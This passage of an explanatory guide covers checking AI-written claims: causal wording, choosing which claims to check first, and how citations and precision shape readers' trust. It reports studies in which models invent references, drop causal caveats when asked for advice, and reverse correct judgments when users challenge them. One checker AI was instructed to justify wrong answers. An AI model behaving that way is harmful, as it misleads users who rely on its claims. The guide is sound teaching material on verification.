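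People make similar changes. In *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026) examined 300 statements from diabetes guidelines, 114 of which were causal. In 31 of the 114 (27%), the wording was stronger than in any of the studies cited.

Some of those changes may be justified, because cautious wording does not always mean weak evidence. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, the medical journal *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it for observational studies. Some authors also write "associated" when they report a trial. One guideline stated that a randomised trial had found increases in the number of people who quit smoking, while the trial's report described the programme as "associated with" quitting.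 The trial's design may well justify the guideline's stronger wording. A source's wording is therefore a reason to check the study's design, but it cannot replace that check.

### Why a supporting source does not settle a cause

A citation checker compares a claim with its source, so it will pass an overclaim that the source also makes. In observational studies, researchers record what happens without deciding who receives which treatment. Wang and Yu (*Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, 2026) examined 91,933 such studies whose conclusions made a causal or correlational claim, and found causal language in 31.7% of them. They classified the conclusions with a program that scored 0.89 out of 1 (macro-F1) on sentences that people had labelled.

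If a model writes that a food "reduces" heart disease and cites one of these papers, the claim may match the paper word for word. The study could still have the same flaw as the invented table, because healthier people may have been more likely to choose the food.

The causal language in these papers is sometimes justified. Some researchers would restrict it to randomised trials, while others argue that careful methods can support it in observational studies. Wang and Yu did not assess the strength of each paper's evidence, but they found causal wording more often in papers by less experienced authors and smaller teams, even after accounting for journal, topic and study design. Word choice seems to depend partly on who is writing, so "reduces" in a paper's conclusion is weak evidence that the study could show a cause.

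A checker can catch more of these errors by comparing the claim with the study's data and methods instead of its conclusion. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) gives its judges the statistical results and a description of the data, and instructs them to penalise claims that "turn association into causation". *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores how far a claim in a published paper goes beyond the paper's own evidence. A program that reads only the abstract may lack the information needed for these comparisons.

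### How well models judge causes

Models can infer a causal link from data that show no correlation. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adapted a test that psychologists use on people. They gave three models 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, showing whether each patient had received a treatment and whether they had recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. If 40 of 100 patients recover with a pill and 40 of 100 without it, the data give no reason to think the pill works.

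The models rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale where 0 meant that it did not work and 100 that it worked perfectly.

| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Ratings were no lower for lists about invented treatments than for lists about real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, so what the models had learned about real drugs probably doesn't explain the ratings. Carro and colleagues note that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which could explain a rating of 10 but hardly an average of 76. All three models are out of date. The team did not run the test on people, so it doesn't show whether the models did worse than a person would.

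Du and colleagues tested ten models on harder problems, with 75 questions about simulated data. Each dataset contained a known trap, such as Simpson's paradox, and models earned points for recognising the trap and dealing with it. The best model, o4-mini, earned 41% of the points when it answered directly and 43% when it could write code to analyse the data. On the questions without hints, it earned 18% directly and 33% with code. Code raised GPT-4.1's overall score more, from 25% to 37%, but lowered the scores of some small models, whose programs often failed.

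Names alone could change a model's conclusion. Du and colleagues gave models data on a drink's effect on health and called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whichever effect the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and effect, so the name didn't change its answer, but it was wrong whenever the drink was harmful. Newer models have replaced all of these and may do much better. The example still suggests replacing the names in a question with neutral ones to see whether the answer changes.

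In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a verdict on 17 hypotheses of the form "diabetes causes renal disease", which four clinicians had already assessed. If a model answered "yes", it also had to supply three papers as evidence.

The eight models' accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, but 11 of the 17 hypotheses were true, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.65. Most models accepted all 11 true hypotheses, and each rejected only one to three of the six false ones. All eight leaned towards "yes", though six false hypotheses are too few for the differences between models to mean much.

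Ahmed and colleagues report that 11% to 58% of the papers were valid, depending on the model, where "valid" means only that a paper with that title exists. The range excludes Mistral, none of whose 46 papers were real. Gemini Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48, and 21 of those 28 supported the hypothesis. The models date from about 2025 or earlier, and several answered from memory, so current chatbots with search would probably invent fewer papers. Finding real papers would not by itself correct a tendency to accept false hypotheses.

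### When the user wants advice

A model that can explain why a correlation is weak evidence may leave the explanation out when someone asks what to do. Okumura (2026) tested this in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, all of which now have successors. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. In one, employees spent 40% less time writing reports after the adoption, but the company had improved its workflow at the same time.

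Each model received every scenario with two kinds of prompt. One was a request to examine the data academically from the perspective of causal relationships, and the other was a request for advice that managers could use in a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group. A general remark such as "please consider carefully" did not count.

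| Model | Cautious when asked to analyse | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after being asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura added one sentence after the advice: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The sentence didn't specify what was wrong, so the models had to find the problems themselves.

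How often responses were cautious depended heavily on the form of the request. In the first experiment, 34 of the 35 cautious responses to requests for advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to introduce AI. In the other five scenarios, the user asked for a recommendation or for help presenting one, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious.

Part of the contrast comes from the test's design, because the academic prompt mentioned causal relationships and the request for advice did not. All the scenarios were also about AI in business. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses, including its own, and Okumura checked only 50 of them by hand. These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a drop of more than 80 points in every model.

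Every scenario had weak evidence, so the experiment can't show whether the follow-up question would also make models doubt a well-established cause. Models can be too sceptical. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims of association. On questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, GPT-5.2 recognised only 20% of the invalid claims because it so often answered "it depends". The much older GPT-4 Turbo recognised 75%. Models that had correctly rejected a causal claim also often accepted it when a user challenged them.

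A change of answer after a follow-up question is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The specific problems listed in a model's reply are more useful because a reader can check them. If one is that the company may have changed its workflow in the same month, the reader can check the company's records.

### Causes of single events

"The bank failed because interest rates rose" is a claim about one event. It differs from the general claim that rising rates make bank failures more likely, and either can be true without the other. For example, rising rates may usually harm banks, even if this bank failed because of fraud. Statistics on many banks can show that the explanation is plausible, but not that it is correct in this case.

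The test is again what would have happened otherwise, in this case whether the bank would have survived if rates had stayed the same. No identical bank exists for comparison, so the evidence has to come from the details of the case. A checker can look at the order of events and at records that link one step to the next, such as accounts showing losses on bonds and then a wave of withdrawals. A checker can also look at similar banks. If most of them survived the same rise in rates, something else must have contributed to the failure, though the rise may still have been necessary.

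A sentence with "because" also often gives only one of several causes. The bank might have survived if it had held more cash or if rates had not risen. Both explanations would then be correct, and a text that gives only one is incomplete. When an official inquiry has examined the failure, it is often safer to write "the inquiry attributed the failure to losses on bonds", which a checker can confirm from the inquiry's report.

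Timing is easy to mistake for a cause. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find misleading passages in news, gives the example of an article that blames a new mayor's policies for a 5% rise in crime the day after the mayor took office. The rise and the date may both be correct, but changes of that size may be normal, and the policies had hardly had time to take effect.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on two ambiguous stories of this kind: one about a surge in emails before a promotion decision, and one about visits by business owners before price changes. People and models rated how likely the events were to be connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". The average rating was 4.34 for the 100 people, 5.54 for GPT-5 and 6.24 for GPT-5.2, though both models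 now have successors.

The models' ratings changed with the evidence. GPT-5.2's rating dropped to 2.55 when the decision came before the emails and the price changes came before the visits, and rose to 6.98 when records showed a direct link. But its rating for the ambiguous version was much closer to 6.98 than to "uncertain". The test used only two stories, but the results suggest that a checker should establish the dates first, since a cause can't come after its effect.

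### Five things to find out

For a general causal claim, a checker can work through five points:

1. **Study design.** Find out how people came to be in one group or the other, from the paper's methods section or the trial register. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) warns that non-random assignment undermines a causal interpretation. The word "trial" is not enough, since some trials do not assign people at random.
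2. **Comparison group.** Find out what happened to people who did not get the treatment. If there was no such group, the improvement might have happened anyway.
3. **Confounders.** List what could affect both the treatment and the outcome, and see whether the researchers measured it and allowed for it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's point that causal conclusions rest on assumptions that the same observational data cannot test.
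4. **Direction.** Make sure that the source reports a fall and not a rise, and consider whether the outcome could have influenced the supposed cause. In one of Okumura's scenarios, companies with AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.
5. **Repetition.** Look for other studies, preferably by other teams. The statistician Ronald Fisher held that no isolated experiment is enough to demonstrate a natural phenomenon. Several news stories about one trial still count as one trial.

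In the sentence about Keller, the study is a trial and the programme "cut" readmissions. The table shows how the five points apply to this sentence, first if the study was a randomised trial and then if it was an observational study that the model mislabelled.

| Point | Randomised trial | Observational study |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chance decided who joined the programme | Patients or their doctors decided |
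| Comparison group | 200 patients assigned to ordinary care | 200 patients who did not join |
| Confounders | Frailty should be similar in both groups, apart from chance | Fitter patients may have been more likely to join |
| Direction | Assignment came before any readmission | Patients who soon went back to hospital may have been unable to join |
| Repetition | Look for other randomised trials | Look for a randomised trial, since other observational studies may share the same confounder |

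If the trial was randomised, the checker should also confirm that the results include everyone assigned to the programme. Frail patients may be the most likely to stop walking, so leaving out those who stopped could make frailty a confounder again.

Chance affects the results of even a well-run trial. With 38 readmitted patients out of 200 in one group and 60 out of 200 in the other, the usual 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 10% to 56%. The trial is good evidence that the programme reduced readmissions among patients like these, but 37% is only its best estimate of the size of the reduction. A fair summary would be "A randomised trial found fewer readmissions with a walking programme, with an estimated reduction of 37%."

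If the study was observational, the claim should not use "cut" or "trial". "Readmissions were 37% lower among patients who joined a walking programme" is accurate. A stronger claim would need an analysis that compares similar patients. In the invented table at the start of this section, comparing fitter patients with each other, and frail patients with each other, removes the whole difference. If the researchers did not record who was frail, they could not make that comparison, and nobody can tell from the paper whether the walking or the patients' fitness accounts for the 37%.

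## Deciding which claims to check first

Checking a year may take a minute and checking a cause half an hour, so someone with a long AI-written report usually has to choose which claims to check. Such text costs much less to produce than to check. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), AI models wrote misleading articles and an AI agent fact-checked them. Articles by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 1.2 to 4.3 US cents each to write and 15 to 18 cents to check, or about 4 to 14 times as much. Checks by people cost far more than checks by an AI agent.

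### A rule for limited time

A simple rule is to start with the checks that prevent the most harm per minute:

> value of a check = chance the claim is wrong × harm if it is wrong × chance the check finds the error ÷ time

Suppose a hospital manager reads the sentence about M. Keller's trial and has to decide whether to pay for a walking programme. All the inputs in the table are invented. Harm is measured in points, and 100 points is the harm of paying for a programme that doesn't work. The last four rows assume that the trial exists.

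| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Harm | Chance the check finds out | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial exists | 20% | 60 | 95% | 3 | 3.80 |
| The programme caused the fall | 40% | 100 | 60% | 30 | 0.80 |
| The fall was 37% | 25% | 30 | 90% | 10 | 0.68 |
| Keller led the trial | 10% | 3 | 99% | 1 | 0.30 |
| The report appeared in 2019 | 10% | 1 | 99% | 1 | 0.10 |

The year comes last because a wrong year would hardly affect the manager's decision, even though nothing in the table is quicker to check. Checking the causal claim takes 30 times as long and may miss an error, but each minute of it is worth about eight times as much as a minute spent checking the year.

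The inputs are rough guesses, so only large differences in the last column matter. If the manager put the harm of a wrong figure at 40 points instead of 30, the figure would move ahead of the cause, but no plausible change would put the year first.

The times are also based on a separate search for each check. But the record that confirms the trial also shows its authors and year, and reading the year there takes about three seconds. This raises the value of checking the year to about 2 points per minute, so it is worth checking while the record is open.

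### Claims that depend on other claims

If the trial doesn't exist, there is no lead author, year or result to check. In the example, the other four checks take 42 minutes in total. Looking for the trial takes 3 minutes and has a 19% chance (0.20 × 0.95) of showing that it doesn't exist. Doing this first saves an average of about 8 minutes on the other checks, so it is worthwhile even without counting the harm of citing an invented trial.

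In a longer text, the checker can look for the claims that most others depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) does this for step-by-step solutions with a graph of which claims follow from which. If the system removes a false claim, it also removes the claims derived from it, even any that are true. *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors (Extended Version)* (2026) applies a similar idea to databases. It directs resource-intensive checks to the entries behind a particular result instead of the whole database. In a report, the checker would start from the recommendation and work back to the claims that support it.

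### Errors that do not change the conclusion

Some errors make no difference to the decision. Suppose the manager would pay for any programme that reduces readmissions by at least 15%. If the model's sentence says 37% and the paper reports 17%, the sentence is wrong but the decision is the same. If the paper's figure would be below 15% in only a third of the likely errors, the average harm of a wrong figure falls from 30 points to 10. The value of checking the figure then falls to 0.23, below the value of checking the author's name. An error in the causal claim would still change the decision, because the programme is useless if it had no effect.

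To test whether a conclusion depends on a claim, a checker can delete the claim, or replace it with a plausible wrong one, and see whether the conclusion still follows. A report's author may conclude too quickly that it does. The programmer Simon Willison describes a $440,000 report for the Australian government by the consulting firm Deloitte, which admitted using generative AI. In September 2025, Deloitte corrected citations, entries in the reference list and the summary of a court case. It said the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, but still agreed to refund part of the fee. Deloitte may be right about the findings, but even a harmless error suggests that the same process may have produced others, so a checker who finds one should raise the estimated chance of error for the remaining claims.

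Removing a detail can also be quicker than checking it. Deleting "published in 2019" takes seconds and matters little to the manager, though it makes the paper harder to find for anyone who wants to look it up. Changing "37% fewer readmissions" to "fewer readmissions" removes the need to check the exact figure, but the trial and the cause still need checking.

Admitting uncertainty about a figure may slightly reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports an experiment in several countries in which people rated numbers as less trustworthy when the message mentioned uncertainty. Ratings fell by 0.15 points when the message gave the uncertainty in numbers and by 0.26 when it used words. A loss this small is worth accepting in order to leave out a figure that nobody has checked.

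### Estimating the inputs

Errors are more likely when the subject is obscure, because models guess more often about facts that were rare in their training data. The chance of error also depends on whether the model had access to a source when it wrote the text. In the HalluHard tests, web search removed most of the failed references but left many claims that the cited sources did not support. For an answer written with search, it makes sense to spend less time checking whether the sources exist and more time checking whether they support the claims.

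Warning signs from the model, such as different answers to the same question, should raise the estimated chance that a claim is wrong. But *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) argues that these signs can differ in reliability between cases that take little effort to check and cases that take a lot, which makes a single ranking of all cases misleading.

Checking only the cases where models disagree can be worse than choosing cases at random. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the results of both methods for groups of AI workers that vote on an answer. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared failure makes each one wrong far more often. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts left after a good verifier has checked about a quarter of the cases.

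| Error rate of each worker in a shared failure | Check close votes first | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

In the second row, 24% of the unanimous answers are wrong, so the best strategy is to check the unanimous answers first. The rates are assumptions, but language models do make some of the same errors, so agreement between several chatbots is a weak reason to skip checking an important claim.

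The chance that a check finds an error depends heavily on who or what does the checking. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) tested whether a language model could find errors that researchers had deliberately put in a table of data from research papers. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 entries that the researchers had swapped between rows or columns, and cited page numbers in support of them. By the rule, such a check is worth little even if it takes no time.

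A low-priced verifier can be less accurate than a program that approves every claim. *DEER* (2025) describes an automatic verifier that costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims and correctly judged 77% of 100 claims that people had labelled. Those people had marked 82 of the claims as supported, so a program that approved everything would have scored 82%. The verifier scored 88.5% on a set to which the researchers had added altered claims.

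A bad verifier can also overturn correct verdicts. In the calculation about voting workers, suppose the verifier is always wrong during a shared failure. With the 80% error rate, checking every case leaves 11.8% of the verdicts wrong, slightly more than checking none (11.6%). Checking only the 8% of cases with the closest votes leaves 10.4% wrong.

Several small checks can be more reliable than one large check that takes the same total time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proves that a person who can put only limited effort into checking can sometimes meet a target for accuracy with several local checks but not with one check of the whole claim. Each local check has to be easy enough to make up for the smaller effort that goes into it. Comparing one row of a table with one figure may be easy enough, but judging a whole page probably isn't.

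How long a check takes depends mostly on whether the source is at hand. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of checking tools on articles with many statistics. They averaged six verdicts in about 24 minutes, or about four minutes each. With the source already open, people can judge a simple detail in under a minute.

It also helps to limit the number of searches for each claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites an experiment by McCleary and Ghawaly in which an AI search agent's accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. The limit may be different for people, but a claim that three good searches haven't settled is a candidate for removal.

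The harm a false claim does depends on what the reader will do with it. A wrong percentage does little harm in private reading, but it may do a great deal in a budget or a patient leaflet. A checker who doesn't know how people will use the text should consider the most serious use that is at all likely.

### How this differs from check-worthiness

According to *Attacks by Content* (2025), human fact-checkers often start with the most harmful claims, and this practice inspired automatic ranking of claims by "check-worthiness". The paper traces this ranking to work by Hassan and colleagues in 2015. Their system, ClaimBuster, separates factual statements worth checking from unimportant factual statements and from sentences that make no factual claim.

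Check-worthiness mostly measures public interest. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) explains that, under the ClaimBuster categories, a claim is check-worthy if its effect on the public makes it important to check. An anecdote about someone's trip to South Africa is factual but unimportant. *MultiCW* (2026), a collection of claims in several languages, counts a claim as check-worthy if it has implications for matters such as health or public policy, is controversial, could change opinions or behaviour, or comes from an influential source. None of these criteria directly measures how likely a claim is to be wrong, though controversial claims may be wrong more often.

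Ranking claims by public interest suits a newsroom, where the audience is the public and politicians choose their own words, but it suits a chatbot's answer less well. The dose of a drug for one patient is of no public interest, but an error could kill the patient. A well-known statistic about a new virus would rank high for check-worthiness even if a model almost never gets it wrong.

Which claims are worth checking also depends on the setting. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compared the task of identifying such claims across political debates, Twitter rumours and Wikipedia sentences that need a citation. A shared approach improved results for the rumours and Wikipedia but not for the debates. *WildClaims* (2025) applied two existing check-worthiness methods to claims from real chatbot conversations, where the person asking may be the only reader.

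Some recent work comes closer to this section's rule. *Attacks by Content* suggests that AI agents could use fewer resources to check claims that have low stakes or are almost certainly right. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) supplements the check-worthiness score with the type of claim, including whether the claim gives a quantity or asserts a correlation or cause. The type can help estimate both how likely a claim is to be wrong and how long it will take to check.

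Another approach uses automatic checks to decide which claims people should review. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used this approach to correct two datasets, and accuracy improved fastest when people started with the items that the automatic check had marked as most doubtful. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, sends a claim to a person when the claim has two possible readings, the checking tools give conflicting results, or the check is inconclusive. Claims that pass checks by several different kinds of tool need less attention.

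### What passing a partial check means

A report that passes a few spot checks may still contain errors. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much confidence a partial check justifies in *More Claims, Less Evidence*. Suppose a report has a 50% chance of being entirely correct, and otherwise contains two false claims. A reader checks five claims at random and finds no errors.

If the report has 10 claims, the reader can now be 82% confident that it is entirely correct. If it has 80 claims, the check would miss two false ones 88% of the time, so confidence rises only from 50% to 53%. Adding true claims to a report with the same two errors therefore makes it more likely to pass the check, and makes passing weaker evidence that the report is correct. To reach 80% confidence, the reader would need to check 5 claims in the short report and 40 in the long one. To reach 90%, the reader would need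 to check 7 in the short report and 53 in the long one.

How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes. If accepting a correct report is worth V and accepting a faulty one costs L, Bańka and Chudziak advise accepting it only when confidence is at least

> L ÷ (V + L)

If a faulty report does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, this gives 90%, which means 53 checks for a report with 80 claims.

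Choosing well can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose warning signs give each of the two false claims an independent 50% chance of being among the five the reader checks. The reader then misses both only 25% of the time, so if all five claims pass, confidence rises to 80%, as it would after 40 random checks. The benefit disappears if the false claims are worded confidently. Bańka and Chudziak also assume that every check is correct and every claim is equally important, so their figures give only a rough sense of scale.

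### Whether readers open the sources

Readers seldom open the sources, so a writer can't rely on them to catch what a partial check misses. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The study was observational, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference in clicks on ordinary results. Many of these people also had no particular reason to check anything.

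Even people who have to judge accuracy open few sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked a very small sample of 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with less accurate references.

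Using a checking tool does not guarantee a proper check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still relied too much on the chatbot. A few checked its answers by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

### What makes readers trust an answer

Citations raise trust in an answer even when they are irrelevant to it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for differences between participants, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and citations taken at random from other people's questions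 raised it by about 0.13.

People looked at the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and looking only meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address. When people looked at random citations, average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from trust in answers without citations. A quick look may remove the unearned trust, but people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to look.

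*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found a smaller effect in a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. Replacing one of an answer's references with a broken or irrelevant link made no significant difference.

Citations that lead directly to the evidence can help readers notice errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that show how a chatbot got a claim from a set of data. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants seemed to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with program code or no explanation.

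Precise figures also tend to sound reliable. Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes research by Oppenheimer and colleagues in which people preferred advisers who gave more precise numbers. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that 163 people playing a price-guessing game preferred advisers who suggested figures such as $63 rather than $60. Precision made the advisers seem more confident but did not show that they knew more.

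Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that precision stops influencing people once they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* found that people believed medical risk estimates more when they were whole numbers than when they had decimal places. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* describes competing predictions, since round numbers are easier to take in. A reader may well trust "37%" more than "about a third", but the size of this effect for chatbots is unknown.

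Rewriting can also make a text seem more credible than it should. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models passed texts about artificial sweeteners from one to the next about 100 times. Readers rated the final versions 0.5 to 1 point more credible on a 7-point scale than the originals, whether those were cautious or assertive.

### Highlights and automated verdicts

Highlighting doubtful words could direct readers to the claims that most need checking. In Li and Aral's experiment, coloured highlights lowered trust by 0.16 points, even though some marked well-supported statements. People also spent about five seconds less on each page. The experiment measured trust in the whole answer, so it doesn't show whether the highlights helped anyone find an error.

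*SpanUQ* (2026) introduces a method for marking uncertain passages and warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. This assumption would be most dangerous for errors that a model repeats with confidence.

Highlighting supporting facts can make checking faster but lead readers to miss more errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged AI answers to maths and reading questions, some with the supporting facts highlighted. With highlights, students spent nearly 25% less time per answer and recognised more of the correct answers (84% against 79%), but they caught fewer of the wrong ones (only 55%).

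Automated verdicts carry a similar risk. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 70% of the details were correct. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation from a second AI. The last column is calculated from the published averages for acceptance and accuracy.

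| Help | Seconds per judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | About 40% |

People with the AI explanation caught far fewer errors than people with the full article (a difference of 1.18 standard deviations), but they accepted nearly all the right answers, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Per minute spent, these two groups caught about the same number of errors, and people with the paragraphs caught about 50% more. For longer answers, such as an article's main finding, people judged more accurately with the full article than with the AI explanation.

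The researchers had instructed the second AI to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants only that a different AI would check it. A neutral checker would probably mislead people less often, but the result shows how readily people accept a wrong verdict that comes with reasons.

A checker can also cast doubt on true statements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. It correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and gave no clear verdict on another 65%. So of the 22 headlines it called false, four were true. That model is very old, but with any checker that makes such mistakes, a reader who sees only the verdict "false" can't tell which of the rejected statements are true.

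### When every claim has to be checked

Triage leaves some errors in the text. Some of them will be serious, because the ranking relies on guesses and errors stated confidently show few warning signs. Spending part of the time on randomly chosen claims gives the checker some chance of finding these errors. A writer can also tell readers which claims were checked, so that they don't assume all of them were.

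In some documents, a single error can do great harm, and under the rule every claim that could contain such an error should be checked. Suppose a dose has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but an error would do 5,000 points of harm on the manager's scale. A two-minute check that finds 99% of errors would then prevent about 25 points of expected harm per minute, more than six times as much as looking for Keller's trial.

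*One note in three* (2026) examined notes by three AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations, and confirmed 37 cases of a wrong dose or measured value. It also confirmed 24 cases in which a note reversed what the patient had reported, for example by recording a symptom the patient had denied.

Court filings also need a full check, because a lawyer is responsible for every authority in a filing and one invented case is inexcusable even if the rest are real. Willison follows a database of legal decisions confirming that someone had submitted AI-invented material to a court. The database grew from 116 cases in late May 2025 to 168 in early July. One trial judge issued an order that relied on invented cases, and an appeal court had to stop it.

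Quotations from real people and accusations against them also belong in this group. In May 2026, the *New York Times* corrected an article that had presented an AI-written summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as his own words. He had not called politicians who changed parties "turncoats" in the speech the article now quotes. Searching the speech would have exposed the error in minutes.

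In documents like these, people can still use the priority rule to order the checks, but not as a reason to skip any. Someone who doesn't have time for every check can shorten the text until they can check all of it. Bańka and Chudziak also suggest limiting the length of AI-written documents when checkers can't keep up.
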